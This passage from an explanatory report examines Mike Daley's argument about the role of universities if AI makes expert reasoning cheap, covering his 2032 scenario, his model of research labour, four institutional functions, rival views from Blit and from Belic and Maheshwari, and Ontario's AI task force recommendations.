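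Western already had rules that could have caught these problems, including procurement and privacy reviews and conflict-of-interest rules for employees who recommend tools to students. The reports do not establish whether the professors went through any of these steps, or why they used an outside site when Ivey already had a secure platform open to students. Keeping the textbook available during the pilot would have given students an alternative if the tutor failed. It would also have let the professors compare students who used the tutor with those who did not, although students who chose the tutor might already have differed from the rest.

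Martha Maznevski, Ivey's associate dean for programs, said the school was reviewing the matter and supported thoughtful uses of AI that followed Western's policies on technology, privacy and data. As of early December 2026, Ivey does not appear to have announced the outcome of its review.

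## What does Daley think universities are for if expert reasoning becomes cheap?

Daley thinks the most important question for universities is what they would be for if anyone could rent expert reasoning. They would still face it even if they settled every question about tutors, exams and data. He discussed it in his early 2026 University Affairs essay, where he also called the effort to stop students using AI a possible "category error". He describes a future that he thinks is plausible and too often dismissed, but says it is not a prophecy.

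### The argument

Daley starts from the premise that universities provide judgment, by which he means the ability to decide what is true, what matters and what to do next. Judgment stayed scarce even after the printing press and then Wikipedia ended the scarcity of facts. For most of modern history, only human brains could supply it. Universities gathered people who had it, trained others, and offered society the resulting research, advice and graduates.

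His second premise is that AI may make this kind of reasoning cheap. He relies mainly on what the computer scientist Rich Sutton called "the bitter lesson", which is that over the history of AI, methods that improve with more computing power have beaten methods built on human insight. He also points to coding tools that by 2025 could write, test and correct a program with little help, and to AI systems that reached the gold-medal standard on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. METR, an organisation that tests AI, had found that the length of tasks AI agents could complete reliably was growing rapidly. Daley accepts that the field has a long record of confident predictions that failed.

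Daley sets his scenario in the spring of 2032. He takes the date from the AI Futures Model, in which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues forecast that by roughly 2032 AI systems may be better than any human at AI research, including research taste, the ability to judge which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. The forecast is a spread of probabilities that depends on stated assumptions, and Daley asks readers only to suppose that it is about right. In his scenario, anyone can use an AI research agent that carries out a whole project, from reading the literature and designing experiments to drafting the paper and answering reviewers.

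A manufacturer that wants advice on a new materials process today would consult a professor, perhaps with a graduate student. In Daley's 2032 scenario, it first asks its own research agent, which is cheaper and can search an enormous range of designs overnight. The professor gives a second opinion or lends a respected name. A deputy minister who needs a quick analysis of a treaty does much the same. Daley sees this as competition rather than an insult to professors, but he expects universities to lose some of their authority as well as the business.

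The third premise is that universities decide slowly. They consult widely because professors expect a share in governing, and Daley considers this a strength in normal times. He fears that AI will improve faster than committees can respond, and that universities will explain away the early signs until it is too late to adapt well. Ontario's record is mixed. The province's AI task force consulted a group of professors in December 2025 and published its report almost six months later, according to the University of Toronto's *Council of Ontario Universities* (2026), an account by its delegate, Rita Kandel. But Western's Senate approved its compulsory AI statement for course outlines in only about two months. Universities can evidently move fast on a narrow rule, though reconsidering what a degree is for would take them much longer.

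Daley concludes that universities should build on what AI cannot easily replicate: granting credentials, forming people's judgment, bringing parties together and being accountable for expert advice.

The argument generalizes too quickly from AI research to all other research. AI research happens almost entirely on computers, so an agent can test an idea as soon as it has one. But a materials process has to work in a factory, and it may take ten years to find out that advice on a treaty was wrong. So even if an agent surpassed every human AI researcher by 2032, it could still need the professor's laboratory.

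### Research and jobs, from 2024 to 2026

In 2024 Daley did not see AI replacing people. He told Barss and Ferguson that when he drafted a grant application, AI found connections he would have missed, but the ideas were still his. He also said that generative AI had already been the main author of several research papers.

That December he tried out a more drastic idea in *What if intelligence were free?*, a post on his blog, Noetic Engines. If AI made expert analysis as available as electricity, he wrote, even the PhD might become a curious relic. Universities could then resemble DARPA, the American defence agency that funds ambitious technology. Anyone might design a fusion reactor with AI's help, but building one would still take specialised facilities and the cooperation of many institutions. A little over a year later he gave a different answer, putting credentials first among the things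 universities should defend.

In June 2025, CP24 (2025) described Daley as less alarmist about jobs than Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had said that AI could eliminate up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years.

His bleakest account dates from late 2025. In Western University's *Research and the commodification of intelligence*, Daley treats a laboratory as a business that combines human effort and AI to produce papers, citations and grants. He assumes that AI's research ability doubles every 16 months while its price falls. The result then depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how readily a laboratory replaces people with AI as AI becomes the better bargain. If the elasticity is above one, demand for human researchers halves every

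16 months ÷ (elasticity − 1).

With an elasticity of 2, that is every 16 months, and with 1.5 it is every 32 months. As the elasticity approaches one, the decline slows toward zero. In a standard model of this kind, an elasticity below one reverses the decline, so laboratories spend a growing share of their money on people.

In what he calls a thought experiment, Daley works out what the steep decline would mean for each job in science and engineering. Tenured professors would manage AI systems, and those who already had grants would win more. Junior professors would compete for tenure against rivals with far more computing power. Paid research posts for graduate students would shrink to the minimum that regulators required, and in computational fields almost to zero. People who handle specimens would keep some work. AI, which criticised Daley's grant drafts in 2024, would write the applications,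 and the staff who used to help with them would move into compliance. He says universities and funders could prevent this outcome by requiring more human oversight, spreading money more evenly and rewarding quality over volume.

By 2026 Daley was taking seriously a possibility he had set aside in 2024 with the words "this is not that day", though he has not said that the day has arrived. In May 2026 he told Western News that "we have created machines that are recognizably intelligent". He also said that universities would matter more than ever as educators, cultural reservoirs and places of discovery, although discovery is the role most at risk in his own model.

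People may keep more of that role than the model implies. Daley allows in his essay that research taste might prove hard to automate, in which case scientists would still choose the questions. If AI speeds up the early stages of research, experiments that need people and equipment could also become the bottleneck. A laboratory with more ideas to test would then have a reason to hire, at least until machines could do the testing too. In *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* (2026), the research group MIT FutureTech called itself "cautiously ambivalent" about AI leaders' predictions for science.

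### The four functions

Daley separates the tasks that experts perform from the functions that institutions serve. AI can increasingly write the analysis or the code, but it cannot easily take over work that depends on legal authority, public trust or physical presence.

Daley says a credential lets employers and professional bodies rely on people without assessing each one from scratch. An AI system could test an engineer's competence, but for now other institutions would not honour a degree it granted. Even a trusted certificate has little value, though, if nobody needs the skill it certifies. After Daley spoke to the Council of Ontario Universities' academic colleagues in April 2026, they discussed whether universities would continue to exist. According to the University of Toronto account, they thought so, because society values proof that a student has spent time developing skills and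 commitment. That led them to ask what universities would be credentialling "if it is not knowledge?" Some employers would pay for proof of commitment, though probably less than for expertise. The university would also have to know that the student had done the work, which Western could not establish in Jacob Shelley's law course.

Daley uses "formation" to mean shaping a person's judgment over time through seminars, supervised practice and growing responsibility. A medical student can memorise the rules of consent from a book, but it is on a hospital ward, with a senior doctor watching, that she learns to notice when a frightened patient has agreed to something he did not understand. Daley calls it a "defensible bet" that formation will be harder for AI to replace than summarising documents, though he admits that universities have often promised to build character and achieved little.

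Forming students' judgment would keep much of its value even if expertise had no market price, because people also need judgment as citizens, parents and patients. But it is harder to fund, since many students borrow for a degree because they expect it to raise their earnings, and seminars cost more per student than lectures. Students also need real junior work to develop judgment, and Daley's model of research removes that work. Rousse and Scapini (2026) observe in the Journal of Expertise that AI so far appears to erode the entry-level work through which people have acquired the judgment to guide it.

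Daley uses "convening" to mean bringing government, industry and the public together on terms that are not purely commercial. If the new materials process might pollute a river, a university could host the manufacturer, the regulator and the people who live downstream, because they trust it to be independent and to still exist in 30 years. But people also accept a university as host because it has experts who understand the chemistry. Daley expects universities to lose some authority when they no longer have the smartest people in the room. A court or a foundation can also host such a meeting.

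Accountability is the most promising of the four. A professor who publishes a finding risks her name and career, and a physician can lose a licence, but an AI system has nothing comparable to lose. Daley therefore suggests that universities might come to guarantee knowledge they did not produce. The manufacturer would get its design from a research agent and pay a university to vouch for it. This works only while someone at the university can tell a good design from a bad one. Otherwise, the university would just be selling insurance, which an insurance company could do better.

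The four functions are therefore most secure if AI does most expert work but people still have to check it, which is a milder future than the one Daley imagines. If machines also did the checking better than anyone, formation would still have a purpose of its own, but the other three would depend on laws and habits that a government could change.

### Is it safer to prepare too early?

Daley lists several ways in which his scenario could fail. Progress might stall for lack of data or energy. Regulation, liability and public distrust might limit what people do with AI, or the systems might remain unreliable where mistakes have serious consequences. He finds all of this plausible, but says it would be worse for a university to prepare too late than to prepare for a change that never comes. It could not recover the lost time, whereas unneeded preparation would only have meant spending some time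 thinking seriously about its future.

That comparison is fair for thinking, which takes little effort, but acting takes more money and carries more risk. A university that moves students from lectures into seminars has to pay more teachers. Early adoption can also damage learning, as it did for the Turkish pupils who practised with a plain chatbot and then did worse on the exam. Some changes are also hard to undo. A department that stops training research assistants because it expects AI to replace them will need years to recover if the forecast is wrong. Daley's argument justifies steps that a university can reverse, such as oral exams in a few courses, and steps that would be worthwhile even without advanced AI, such as better supervision. It gives much weaker support to rebuilding a whole institution around advanced AI that may not arrive.

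Joël Blit, an economist at the University of Waterloo, wants universities to go further. In University Affairs' *The race to reimagine higher education*, he argues that universities have lasted because they depend on tacit knowledge, know-how that experts cannot fully explain. A good teacher, for example, senses that a student is confused before the student can say so. Programmers could not automate such skill while they had to write out every step, but machine learning systems learn it from examples. Blit expects universities to adopt AI in three stages, first using it for existing tasks, then redesigning courses and research around it, and later combining it with technologies such as robotics to create new ones. He compares the second stage to electricity, which transformed manufacturing only when owners redesigned their factories. He thinks the greatest danger is moving too slowly.

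Daley's argument starts from a supposition, but Blit predicts that "the AI university is coming". Most of Blit's evidence comes from experiments in which people wrote, programmed or learned particular topics faster with AI. These experiments give good reason to use AI for such tasks, but they don't show that a redesigned university would teach better over four years. Blit's theory also suggests that formation is less safe from automation than Daley hopes. One of Blit's examples of tacit knowledge is a supervisor's sense of when graduate students need freedom and when they need structure. If machines can learn that, they can do part of the work of forming students.

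Jelena Belic and Kritika Maheshwari (2026), philosophers at Leiden University and TU Delft, take the opposite side in a Times Higher Education article, *Reshaping universities to suit the untested AI economy is wrong*. They say nobody knows whether AI will mostly assist workers or replace them, so it makes little sense to reorganise universities around working alongside AI. They also doubt that "AI skills" are a separate subject. They argue that students need knowledge and critical reasoning before they can judge what AI produces, and universities already teach both. Employers can better teach students to use a particular tool, a skill that may be out of date in a year or two. Belic and Maheshwari would let students experiment with AI and would offer courses on how it works, when it fails and whose interests it serves.

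These objections count more against Blit than against the essay, because Daley's four functions do not depend on teaching AI skills. Belic and Maheshwari even strengthen his case for formation by pointing out that the value of independent thought and civic virtue never depended on wages, so a fall in the price of expertise would not reduce it. They disagree with him on timing, since they want firm evidence about learning before universities adopt AI wholesale. Waiting for that evidence is sensible for new classroom tools but less practical for assessment, because students already have chatbots, and a university that wants to teach independent thought has to find out whether its students are thinking for themselves.

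### The Ontario task force

On 29 May 2026 the Council of Ontario Universities published a report by its AI task force, with Vivek Goel, the president of the University of Waterloo, as chair and Daley as vice-chair. Council of Ontario Universities' *COU Launches AI Task Force Report on May 29, 2026* (2026) lists eight members, including senior managers of finance, research, teaching and IT from other universities, so the report can't be taken as Daley's own opinion.

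In *Charting a Path Forward for Ontario Universities in the Age of AI* (2026), the council set out four pillars:

- preparing students and workers for a future with AI
- helping industry to adopt AI
- using AI responsibly in teaching, research and administration
- building public trust through transparency and accountability.

OCAD University, which had a member on the task force, and University Affairs' *Universities urged to work together to ramp up AI adoption* describe the recommendations. The main ones are:

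| Addressed to | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Federal government | Invest in secure research infrastructure under Canadian control, research talent and training; help turn university research into Canadian products |
| Ontario government | Be an early user of AI developed at the province's universities; support shared purchasing and infrastructure based in Ontario |
| Universities | Build AI literacy into all programmes; adapt assessment and research; keep human oversight; share training, platforms and services; limit AI's environmental footprint |

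The report and the essay have much in common. The task force advised universities to plan for both gradual and rapid change, assess judgment and critical thinking, invest in their ability to bring partners together, and prioritize human contributions such as fieldwork and community engagement. Its concern with public trust is close to Daley's idea of the university as guarantor.

But the task force mostly addressed how universities can use AI well and help others do so. Two of its pillars are based on the assumption that employers will want graduates who know AI and that companies will want universities' help in adopting it. The manufacturer in Daley's 2032 scenario needs much less of either. The task force also wanted more coordination than Daley usually favours, with shared platforms and joint purchasing across the province, though instructors would still be free to decide what happens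 in their courses.

It was also more specific about money than the essay. Its consultations identified financing as a significant barrier, and it warned that smaller universities could fall behind. BetaKit's *Ontario universities’ report says schools must help students use AI properly* likewise reported that institutions need larger budgets and more expertise. In his essay, Daley doesn't estimate what expanding seminars and supervised practice would cost or say who would pay.
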